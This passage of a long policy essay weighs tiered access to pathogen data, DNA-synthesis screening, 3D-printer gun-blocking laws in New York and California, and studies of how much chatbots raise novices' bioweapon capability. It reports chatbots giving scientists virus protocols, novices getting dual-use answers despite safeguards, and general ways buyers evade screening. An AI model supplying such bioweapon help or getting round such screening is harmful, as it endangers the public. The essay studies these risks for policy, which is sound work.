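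| BDL-2 | Functional data on host range, survival outside a host, jumps to humans and evasion of tests, for virus families likely to cause pandemics in animals | People with a verified identity | The same, plus physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Functional data on spread, severity, immune escape and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | People with approval for a particular use | The same, inside a secure research environment with closer monitoring |
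| BDL-4 | Functional data on variants that spread better, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than known natural forms, for families likely to cause human pandemics | People who have passed screening in advance | The same, plus facial recognition and fuller records of where data came from and went |

In the secure environments for the top two levels, researchers send in their code, a protected computer runs it on the data, and somebody checks the results before releasing them. Researchers never download the dataset, and if they train an AI model on very hazardous material, the model's weights stay inside too. Pannu pointed to OpenSAFELY, a British service that lets researchers analyse the health records of most of the population without seeing them. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown this can work for very large AI training runs, and that one technology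 they would like to use, which hides data even while a computer is working on them, has unsolved problems.

Several of the other safeguards are also immature. Marks hidden in a sequence may not survive editing. Software that spots suspicious users needs a record of normal behaviour, which doesn't exist yet. Without one, it will flag many innocent people. The lowest restricted tier depends on familiar tools such as logs and download limits, so it would be much easier to introduce than BDL-3 or BDL-4.

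### Why functional data rank higher

The complete genome of a deadly virus sits at BDL-1, while a table of laboratory measurements can be BDL-4, because of what a model can learn from each. From genomes, it can learn what real viruses look like. To learn which changes make a virus more contagious, it would probably need examples in which scientists have measured the effect, because cells and bodies are complicated and the consequences of a genetic change are hard to predict from the genome alone. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, an earlier paper by Pannu and several of the same authors, had already described such measurements, called functional data, as a current barrier to more capable models.

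Functional data are also easier to control. A genome can come from any hospital with a sequencing machine, while functional measurements require skilled staff and a lot of money. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies report, notes that good, well-organised biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas. Most of the dangerous datasets may therefore not exist yet. The proposal applies only to new data, so every genome now in GenBank would stay there.

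Some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and the authors acknowledge that the framework will need revision if such models keep improving. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts also doubt that withholding pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Some early evidence does support the framework. AI developers who left viral data out of training got models that were worse at virus-related tasks.

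If sequences alone turn out to be enough to train a dangerous model, regulators might be tempted to move genomes to a more restricted level. That would do great harm, because genomes are the first data doctors need in an outbreak. I suspect the proposal's burden is reasonable only if functional data really is the bottleneck, which is still a hypothesis.

The scale is also a poor fit for the one-sentence announcement that Esvelt fears, which might contain no dataset at all.

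### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. The board would write the classification rules, which would bind private companies as well as people with federal grants. Scientists would use a simple tool to classify their own data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would check the result.

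The authors learned some of this from NIH's handling of human genetic data, where access committees can take months and researchers complain that refusals are arbitrary and hard to appeal. The authors therefore want guaranteed deadlines and an appeal to a neutral body. These safeguards cover much of what the Supreme Court demanded of film censors in *Freedman*, though the authors don't say the Board should have to go to court or carry the burden of proof.

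They also want clear rules that leave little room for personal judgment, and criticise older policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated". Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something. They expect the Board to replace this wording with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until it does, a cautious university lawyer could put a lot of harmless data in a higher level than necessary.

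A privately funded scientist who wanted to post a BDL-4 dataset could still challenge the law as a prior restraint. The government would have a stronger defense than it had in the *Progressive* case, because qualified researchers could use the data and the scientist could publish her conclusions. Offering access makes a restriction narrower, as strict scrutiny requires. It also makes total secrecy harder to defend, since a judge could ask why vetting wouldn't have been enough.

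### What open data did in January 2020

Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, when time was very valuable, official control delayed the release of the virus's genome. On 10 January 2020 (already the 11th in China), a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai made the first genome of the new coronavirus public through an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes. Pannu noted that Zhang did not ask the Chinese government for permission. The Associated Press later reported that Chinese state laboratories had decoded the virus more than a week earlier and that officials had held the results back.

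Moderna and NIH had settled on their vaccine's design by 13 January. They were that quick because scientists had spent years studying the related virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, and knew that the spike protein on its surface was the right target. Pannu thinks this earlier research gets too little credit. Trials, manufacturing and distribution took far longer than the design.

Open archives helped with testing even before the genome came out. Christian Drosten's laboratory in Berlin heard reports of a SARS-like virus, took related sequences from GenBank and began designing a test. The WHO published a version of it on 13 January. Later in the pandemic, measurements of how changes in the virus affected antibodies helped doctors judge which treatments would still work against new variants. Those measurements are the kind of functional data that BDL would restrict most.

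*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, argues that much of the early laboratory work on how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, and that even modest delays could have slowed vaccines, tests and the models that guided public-health decisions. The post is favorable to the proposal and describes the risk of delay as a problem of implementation.

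The genome itself would probably have counted as BDL-1. Read literally, that level would have required a managed service that logs access, instead of a public page that anyone could read anonymously. This might have delayed a prepared vaccine company by minutes, but a laboratory with no account could have waited much longer. For the functional data, the damage would have depended mostly on how many people already had clearance. A system could let thousands of researchers start at once if it had accredited them in quiet years, but it would be close to useless if it began checking identities during an epidemic.

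The *Science* paper anticipated this problem and suggested that expert panels could lift restrictions on relevant data during an outbreak. The companion paper would remove them for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak". But somebody has to decide when an outbreak is significant. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, almost three weeks after the genome appeared, and first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. A panel that waited for either announcement would have released the data too late for the vaccine designers.

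A better rule might reverse the default, so that data on any virus newly found in sick people stay open unless the panel votes to restrict them. That would protect the response to another pandemic like COVID, but nobody could take the data back when the outbreak ended. Because a bad pandemic produces far more functional data than ordinary research does, this exception could release a larger amount of dangerous data than the rule ever restricts.

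Preparation between outbreaks matters too. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* lists large shared datasets that have already helped, including CEPI's knowledge base on unknown future diseases. CEPI is a vaccine-funding coalition that wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat. Restricted data could still serve such a project if its scientists have clearance, but they would be less useful to an outsider who might have noticed something the project missed.

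### Poorer countries and the duty to share

Researchers in the places where new viruses are most likely to appear may have the least chance of getting clearance. A university in a poor country may lack the security hardware, fast connection or administrative staff needed for the upper levels. Bloomfield and colleagues propose public money to build a secure platform that small laboratories could use, with fees to keep it running. But they have American institutions in mind, and fees that a laboratory in Boston could easily pay may be a burden for one in Kinshasa.

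Some countries have also resented how they were treated after sharing viruses or data. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO's laboratories because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Countries took until 2011 to agree on a framework that links sharing pandemic flu viruses to receiving a share of the benefits. When scientists in southern Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID in 2021, many governments responded by banning travellers from the region. A country that sends its viruses abroad and then has to apply to a foreign board to study the results might reasonably stop sending them.

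According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, the WHO considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics and for tracking drug resistance. The International Health Regulations require governments to promptly give the WHO detailed information about serious outbreaks, including laboratory results where possible. The Pandemic Agreement that WHO members adopted in 2025 goes further and provides for a system of sharing pathogens and their sequences in return for benefits such as vaccines, though it left the details to an annex.

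These duties don't obviously conflict with tiered access. A government can send data to the WHO, and to any laboratory that needs them, without making them available to anonymous users. Pannu told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access", and if that includes researchers everywhere, governments could still meet most of their international duties. A system that in practice recognised only researchers from rich or friendly countries would conflict with those duties. Washington already refuses to fund life-science research in countries of concern, and scientists from those countries would probably not find it easy to get BDL-4 clearance.

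The GISAID database shows that mild controls can increase sharing. It opened in 2008 for flu data and later held millions of coronavirus genomes. Users must identify themselves and agree to credit the people who supplied the data, and many countries that distrusted fully open archives were willing to contribute on those terms. But in 2023 *Science* reported complaints from researchers who had lost access to GISAID without a clear explanation. Deadlines and appeals would have helped them. Under BDL, the same protections would help a scientist in Jakarta only if a board in Washington had to hear appeals from foreign researchers too.

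## The case for guarding machines and materials instead of information

A genome or a gun file can't hurt anyone until a machine has made something from it, so a government could guard the machine instead of the file. If pathogen data stayed open and the checks came when somebody tried to turn it into DNA, a scientist in Jakarta wouldn't need clearance from a board in Washington to read it. Supporters of this approach don't have to settle whether code is speech or have officials decide what the public may read.

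Screening works in much the same way for guns and viruses. 3D printers and DNA synthesisers both work from digital files. Before the machine starts, software can compare the file with a library of forbidden designs and stop the job if it finds a close match. Many DNA companies have done this voluntarily for well over a decade. Two large states passed laws in 2026 that may eventually require 3D printers to screen for guns, but no printer has to comply yet.

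### Kits, logs and the Supreme Court

American gun law already mostly regulates objects. A licensed dealer must check the buyer's background, and the gun must carry a serial number. Mail-order kits let people avoid both, because the buyer received parts that were not quite a gun and finished the work at home. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treated many kits as guns.

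The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). According to the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company*, the Court reasoned that a kit can count as a gun in the way that an IKEA flat-pack counts as a table. Justice Gorsuch limited the comparison, writing that "few would call a pile of unfinished logs a table".

Someone with a 3D printer starts with raw materials, which the ATF rule excludes. The exclusion covers liquid polymer and unformed blocks of metal, so a spool of plastic is not a gun part under federal law. California challenged the exclusion, but in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the state lacked standing. The *VanDerStok* decision doesn't help with files either. Barros Farrar points out in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the Court never considered whether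 a gun blueprint is more like speech or more like a component.

Most ghost guns still come from kits, but 3D printing may matter more as the kit rule takes effect. The Los Angeles Times reports that a basic printer now costs about $200 and a spool of plastic $20 to $30.

### New York's printer law

New York's governor signed the state budget on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). One part, set out in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". The machine must not print anything until an algorithm has checked that the file would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The definition of a printer includes machines that cut material away, so the law also covers metal milling, which the EFF in 2018 considered more relevant than plastic printing.

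Nobody yet knows whether such an algorithm would work well enough. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) therefore creates a working group of experts, which has a year to recommend minimum standards. Officials then have nine months to write the rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If the experts conclude that blocking isn't technically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue any rules until they find that it is.

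Gunsmiths with both a state and a federal licence can ask the attorney general for permission to buy an unrestricted machine. The EFF complained in April that the bill had no exceptions, but the final law includes this one. A seller that counts as a member of the gun industry risks a penalty of $5,000 per machine. The attorney general or anyone harmed by the sale could sue any seller.

The law also authorises the state to build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized. Printer manufacturers and some outside experts could use the library to develop their software, but could not publish its contents. So even a policy of guarding the machine requires someone to collect the dangerous files and keep them secure. The same budget also made distributing gun files a felony, so New York was restricting information as well as guarding machines.

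### California waits for a standard

California's governor signed AB 2047 on 26 September, according to *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). In May, Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reported that an earlier version made it a misdemeanour to disable a printer's blocking system. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), dropped that offence and made the rest of the law depend on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards.

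From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has up to two years to issue its requirements. The ban on selling other printers begins a year later. If ASTM publishes nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never take effect. If ASTM publishes a standard just before that deadline, the ban could begin as late as 2032.

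The law exempts printers used only to make film props, after prop makers objected to an earlier draft. It uses an existing definition that covers machines that build objects in layers, so unlike New York's law, it doesn't apply to milling machines.

### A lawsuit over plastic

In October 2026 San Diego County went one step further back in the supply chain and sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers. The county alleges that the company made a "strategic business choice" to sell filament to Californians for building illegal guns. According to the Los Angeles Times, police found Polymaker's filament in the home workshop of a 16-year-old whom the county describes as a would-be school shooter. Polymaker did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

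California law gives such a case some basis because it prohibits "knowingly, willfully, or recklessly" aiding or promoting the illegal manufacture of guns, according to a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). But filament for a gun is identical to filament for a toy, so no software can tell from a spool what it will become. The county therefore relies on how the company sold the filament, particularly its alleged use of influencers who specialise in printed guns.

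This makes the case partly about speech. A court that found Polymaker liable would be punishing it for what it said to customers and what it intended, much as *Rice* allowed a jury to consider the purpose of the *Hit Man* manual. In his *VanDerStok* dissent, Justice Thomas objected that a piece of metal could become a regulated gun part because of the manufacturer's "marketing materials". Some of the evidence also seems thin. The suit cites Proposition 65 notices on Polymaker's website as a sign that it targets Californians, but those are chemical warnings that California requires.

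### Would print blocking work?

Before New York's law passed, the EFF argued that guns are poorly suited to matching software. Photocopiers can recognise a banknote because it has one exact design, but a gun is any set of parts that performs a few simple mechanical functions, so a library of gun designs could never be complete. People who want to print a gun can change the design or build their own printer. If engineers loosen the matching to catch altered files, the software will also block more harmless objects.

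Rory Mir of the EFF told the Associated Press that a harmless pipe could look like a gun part, and that an S-shaped wall hanger could look like a device that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun (Lieb, 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*). Mir also worried that printers would send private designs to a remote server for checking.

John Commerford of the National Rifle Association told Lieb that homemade guns are a "time-honored American tradition" and that these measures restrict only people who follow the law. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, backs the legislation in both states but says "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. He estimates that the world already has more than three million 3D printers, and a ban on new sales would not affect them.

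Supporters reply that blocking doesn't have to stop everyone. Barros Farrar describes their argument as a bet that most people who might print a gun will give up if the first attempt fails. This is plausible for impulsive teenagers. Everytown's *Leading the Way* describes police finding 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. Somebody that committed might well have found a way around the software, although it might also have kept him from starting.

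The main reassurance about accuracy comes from an employee of Physna, which makes shape-matching software. He told Lieb that the technology is "mature" and ready for this use. Physna could profit from a mandate, so New York's working group should test that claim on thousands of ordinary household prints before relying on it. Neither state has yet decided how many missed guns or false alarms it would accept.

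In the longer term, the EFF fears that governments and companies will find other uses for the system. Barros Farrar mentions spare parts, fan art of popular characters, and the whistles that protesters printed for demonstrations against the US immigration authorities. Nobody has proposed blocking these, but once every printer checks a library, a legislature could ban a new object by adding a file, which is much easier than persuading manufacturers to install the system.

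For people who care mainly about free speech, blocking the printing of guns has one clear advantage over New Jersey's ban on files. Alex Holladay's fellow plaintiffs could keep their joke pistol online for anyone to study, and the state would prevent only the printing. They would probably not be satisfied, since they also want to make guns, but that dispute is about the Second Amendment rather than the First.

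### How DNA companies check an order

A scientist who needs a piece of DNA usually submits the sequence on a supplier's website and receives the molecule in the post. Jason Gammack, whose company is one of those suppliers, describes how it screens orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, its staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

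This second step is the main difference from a blocked printer. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses, so the supplier can't simply refuse every order that matches. Instead, a person asks the customer questions. The customer's identity is a separate safeguard, because an order that would look routine from a vaccine laboratory should look very strange from a private flat.

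Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a common screening protocol, but Gammack calls this "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, and a company that skips it may win customers whom a careful competitor turned away.

The checks have also failed in tests. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, Esvelt's group at MIT placed disguised orders with several dozen suppliers, most of which filled them. The buyers were biosecurity researchers, which suppliers could fairly cite in their defense, but few suppliers seem to have noticed anything to question. Someone also has to pay for regular updates to the software, as the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out, because AI design tools like those Wittmann and colleagues used will keep improving.

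### The rules in force

The US government first issued guidance on screening in 2010, and compliance was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how officials later made screening a condition of federal research funding, until President Trump's May 2025 order on risky biological research left the requirement in doubt. The order called for a replacement within about three months, but the White House did not issue it until 5 November 2026, some fifteen months late.

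The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy under which anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the synthesisers that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report concerning orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers with simulated attacks, whereas the government previously relied largely on suppliers' own assurances.

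A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. However, the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027. It also doesn't bind private laboratories that take no federal money or suppliers that sell only to them, and a later president could withdraw it.

Only Congress can close that gap for the whole country. Senator Tom Cotton's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A second bill is before the House. Support is unusually broad. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced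 an open letter signed by the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and leaders of American DNA companies, among others. But neither bill has passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the combined version early in the next Congress.

Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act, which can't take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it. Both already have export controls that cover genetic material from listed pathogens, but these don't require suppliers to screen domestic orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty,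 because foreign suppliers would adopt them to keep their American customers. That would work much better if the rules covered every American customer.

### The two control points compared

| | Gun files at a 3D printer | Pathogen sequences at a DNA supplier |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Pipes, hooks and other simple shapes may resemble gun parts, and no human is on hand to reconsider | Harmless sequences may resemble dangerous ones, but staff can question the customer and approve the order |
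| Secrecy of the library | New York will restrict access, though many of the files are already online | Many of the genomes are public; the sensitive knowledge is what a supplier would miss |
| Surveillance of lawful users | Software examines every job, including private designs made at home | The supplier sees every order anyway, but now adds identity checks, long-term records and reports to the authorities |
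| Number of places to control | Millions of printers, besides milling machines | Probably dozens to a few hundred companies, besides machines in laboratories |

DNA screening looks much easier to defend than printer screening on false alarms and surveillance. A customer who orders DNA has already shown the sequence to a company, usually through a university account, and can spend a day answering questions. Someone printing a shelf bracket at home has not shown the design to anyone and expects the printer to start immediately. SecureDNA, a free screening service that Esvelt helped found, compares orders with its list of hazards in encrypted form, so it never sees what the customer ordered. Printers could in principle use a similar method, which could narrow the difference.

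Hiding New York's library would achieve little, because a would-be gunmaker can find the files elsewhere and try them on a printer at home until one works. A would-be bioterrorist can't experiment so freely, since each attempt goes to a company that may report him. The funder Sentinel Bio therefore wants to keep attackers from learning which companies might let an order through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) lists this "strategic ambiguity" among its goals for 2030. The goal conflicts with the usual way of enforcing safety rules, which is to publish the names of the companies that fail.

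### Do fewer suppliers make a stronger control point?

DNA suppliers are few enough that an inspector can visit all of them, and each has a reputation and a business to lose. No government could inspect every home with a 3D printer. Making long pieces of DNA also takes specialised chemistry, so an attacker can't replace a supplier as easily as a hobbyist can build a printer.

But the attacker needs only one supplier to make a mistake. Another of Sentinel's goals is for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If every supplier screens orders and 90% of them catch dangerous sequences, a buyer who tries suppliers at random has a 10% chance of success with the first. By the seventh, his chance of having found one that misses the sequence is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

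If a refusal delays a buyer only a little, 90% accuracy gives poor protection against a patient one. It gives much better protection if suppliers report refused orders promptly, because nine times out of ten his first attempt would alert the authorities. The reporting duty in the new US policy may therefore matter more than further improvements in the software. Monrad and colleagues seem to be moving toward this view, since they now describe relaying signs of misuse to the police as an increasingly crucial complement to refusing orders. A printer that blocks a job doesn't alert the authorities unless it also reports its owner. Neither state's printer law requires such reporting, and the EFF would certainly fight it.

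The small number of suppliers has to be weighed against the higher stakes. Printer software that stopped half of all attempts to print a gun might prevent a useful number of shootings, but a biological control that failed half the time would be close to worthless if a single successful attack could start a pandemic. DNA screening is probably the stronger of the two controls today, but it also has to be far more reliable. Monrad and colleagues, who support screening, concede that technical advances could make it less robust than they had hoped. They have started to work on other points in the supply chain, such as automated laboratories and the trade in live pathogens, which an attacker might obtain without ordering any DNA.

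Benchtop synthesisers could also remove much of the advantage of having few suppliers. These machines make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so the control point, as with a 3D printer, is a machine on the user's premises. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework recommended that manufacturers build screening into the machines. The stricter November policy requires a certified machine to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their plan, but as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them. The policy also applies only to buyers with federal funding, so a private laboratory may still buy a machine without the lock if it can find a seller.

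## How much information adds when skill and materials are scarce

Checks on printers and DNA suppliers matter most if an attacker who got the materials could do the rest. People who study biological weapons disagree about whether that is true. Some think hands-on skill is the main obstacle, so hiding a genome or a protocol mostly hinders honest scientists, because the attackers it stops would have failed anyway. Others think good instructions or a patient teacher can replace much of that skill, so restricting information could prevent a great deal of harm. They disagree about "uplift", the researchers' term for how much a tool or piece of information raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

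Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of finding correct instructions, a 2% chance of having the necessary skill and a 50% chance of getting the materials. If he needs all three and the chances are independent, he has a one in 200 chance of success. Perfect instructions would double that to one in 100. A teacher who gave him perfect instructions and also raised his chance of having the skill to 20% would bring it to one in ten. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether information can raise an attacker's chance of having the skill.

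### Homemade guns and where they come from

The number of suspected homemade guns that American police recovered and sent for tracing rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*. It had already reached 27,232 in 2022. The agency thinks people were making more of these guns and police were getting better at recognising them. About a fifth of the 2023 total were conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun.

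Nobody knows how many of these guns came from a printer, because the federal figures don't count printed guns separately (Lieb, 2026, *‘It’s not going to work’*). An earlier audit by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that ATF knew of only a limited number of printed guns in crimes, and law enforcement officials still describe mail-order kits as far more common, according to the Los Angeles Times. In August 2024, ATF changed its tracing software to make it easier for police to report printed guns, which may eventually produce an actual count.

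California has newer figures. Police there reported 1,407 crime guns without serial numbers in 2015 and 13,251 in 2021, according to the California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026). The number then fell every year, to 8,877 in 2025, a third below the peak. (Not all of these are ghost guns. Some are factory guns whose serial numbers somebody has removed, or guns that predate the federal law of 1968.)

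Gun files stayed online and printers remained cheap throughout that decline, which suggests that kits, rather than files, were the main source of these guns. Reason reported that one kit company, Polymer80, had sold more than 200,000 unserialised kits in California over six years. The company shut down after the Supreme Court upheld the federal kit rule in 2025. The decline started well before that ruling, so the state's lawsuits and laws, or the kit rule itself, which took effect in August 2022, probably explain the early part. The California figures can't rule out that printed guns became more common while kit guns fell faster. They also may not describe the rest of the country, where annual recoveries were about five times as high in 2022 and 2023 as in the five years before.

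Skill is no longer much of a barrier. Reason's reporter assembled a pistol from a printed frame and metal parts bought online in a little over half an hour, and a rifle the same afternoon. An activist told the magazine that she had printed a gun within two hours of receiving a $200 printer. Both wanted to show that gun control is failing, but San Diego County's lawyers, who are on the other side of that debate, make a similar claim in their suit against the filament company, alleging that anyone with a printer can have a working gun in less than nine hours.

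The reporter also had Alex Holladay watching him work. Even so, the magazine slipped out of the pistol when he fired it, and Holladay said a little more gunsmithing would fix the problem. The story shows what a beginner can do with a file, a printer, factory-made metal parts and an expert in the room, but it is weaker evidence of what a beginner could do alone with the file.

Guns can be made with almost no bought parts. In November 2021, investigators searched the Wisconsin basement of a convicted felon who was 3D-printing guns and trading some for methamphetamine. They found a working plastic pistol that did not set off an airport-standard metal detector. ATF calls this the first documented police seizure of its kind. It came more than eight years after people had downloaded the Liberator files hundreds of thousands of times, which suggests that very few of them wanted such a gun badly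 enough to make one and commit crimes with it.

Most American criminals can get a gun more easily than by making one. About five in six of the crime guns that California police reported in 2025 had serial numbers, so they were originally made in factories. A blueprint file adds little for someone who can buy a stolen pistol, but it adds more for a teenager with no criminal contacts, and probably a lot more in a country where illegal guns are scarce and expensive.

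### What a written protocol leaves out

In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. The design was in print and the scientists were experts, but he found that nobody got the laser to work from publications alone. Those who succeeded had spent time with someone who had already built one. The publications lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill whose absence Sandbrink thought made biological protocols so incomplete.

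Some tacit knowledge is physical or perceptual skill, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. This takes practice, though a teacher can shorten it by explaining what went wrong. The rest is knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down, such as which of two suppliers' products works. A good enough teacher could put this into words, even at a distance.

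Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that lacked both. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security. The cult had money, a virologist and several years to work, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, apparently because the bacteria were a harmless vaccine strain. Its chemists did better, and in 1995 the cult killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Danzig and colleagues blamed the biological failure partly on missing skills and partly on the cult's leaders, who misjudged their own programmes. They still considered groups like Aum dangerous and compared the risk to Russian roulette, because most such groups would fail but one might succeed.

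The Soviet programme had the expertise that Aum lacked, and employed tens of thousands of people over roughly two decades. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) describes how the Soviets moved production of an existing anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan. Even with written protocols and experienced staff from the older sites, the plant needed several years. Secrecy made the work harder because it stopped scientists from comparing notes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concluded that a weapons programme depends heavily on keeping a team together and letting its members learn from each other, and that this shared experience is much harder to steal than a document.

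These histories are good evidence that having a written protocol doesn't mean someone can carry it out. They are less useful for predicting what a modern attacker could do, because both programmes ended before anyone could order DNA online, watch a laboratory technique on video, or get help from an AI model at any hour without explaining what the project was for. They also tell us little about people who already have the skill. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI blamed a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial.

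### Test scores

Language models now do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In the best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, Götting and colleagues (2025) asked virologists hard troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The virologists, who could use the internet, averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and outperformed 94% of the virologists. According to the unsigned article *Bio hazards*, the latest models score 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

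A model's high score doesn't mean that a beginner can get the same answers out of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested this by giving novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could provide. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

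### Text that experts judge

Some studies go beyond tests and ask people to write a plan, which specialists then grade. In early trials, language models helped little. In 2024, RAND researchers found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model, and OpenAI found at most a mild improvement with GPT-4. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as an internet-only group on plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Late that year, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a language model made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for producing a virus.

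These trials used different tasks and marking schemes, so their results don't form a clear trend. The developers' trials are also open to bias because each company was assessing its own product, although Anthropic had no commercial reason to want the 2025 result.

Journalists have since shown the public what such text looks like. Gabriel J.X. Dance's New York Times investigation, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026), drew on more than a dozen conversations between scientists and chatbots. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by an AI company to test its chatbot, said that it "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Another scientist asked a Google tool for a protocol for a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words. He said the answer contained errors but could still have greatly helped someone with bad intentions.

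The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons specialist, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus and compared the job to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, but he too worried about experienced people. The companies replied that the chats lacked the detail needed to cause harm, and Google added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests.

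Nearly all the people asking these questions were experts. Relman could tell that the answers were good because he already knew the subject, but a beginner who received the same 8,000 words would not know which parts were wrong. Kevin Esvelt's 2023 demonstration has the same limitation. He used ChatGPT's instructions to gather the unassembled ingredients of a dangerous pathogen, and a colleague carried them into a White House meeting in a box. This showed that the instructions were accurate and the materials were obtainable, but not that a novice could have assembled them.

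On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Many of them may have been curious, testing the safeguards or researching fiction, but at least one suspect seems to have been serious. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of trying to extract the poison ricin for an Islamic State attack. An investigator told The New York Times that the man had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI answered that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. The case is evidence that such people use chatbots, but he never completed an attack, so we can't tell whether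 the chatbots helped.

### Completed laboratory work

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial of hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters turned off. Participants received no training beyond safety instruction and four hours of practice with language models, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

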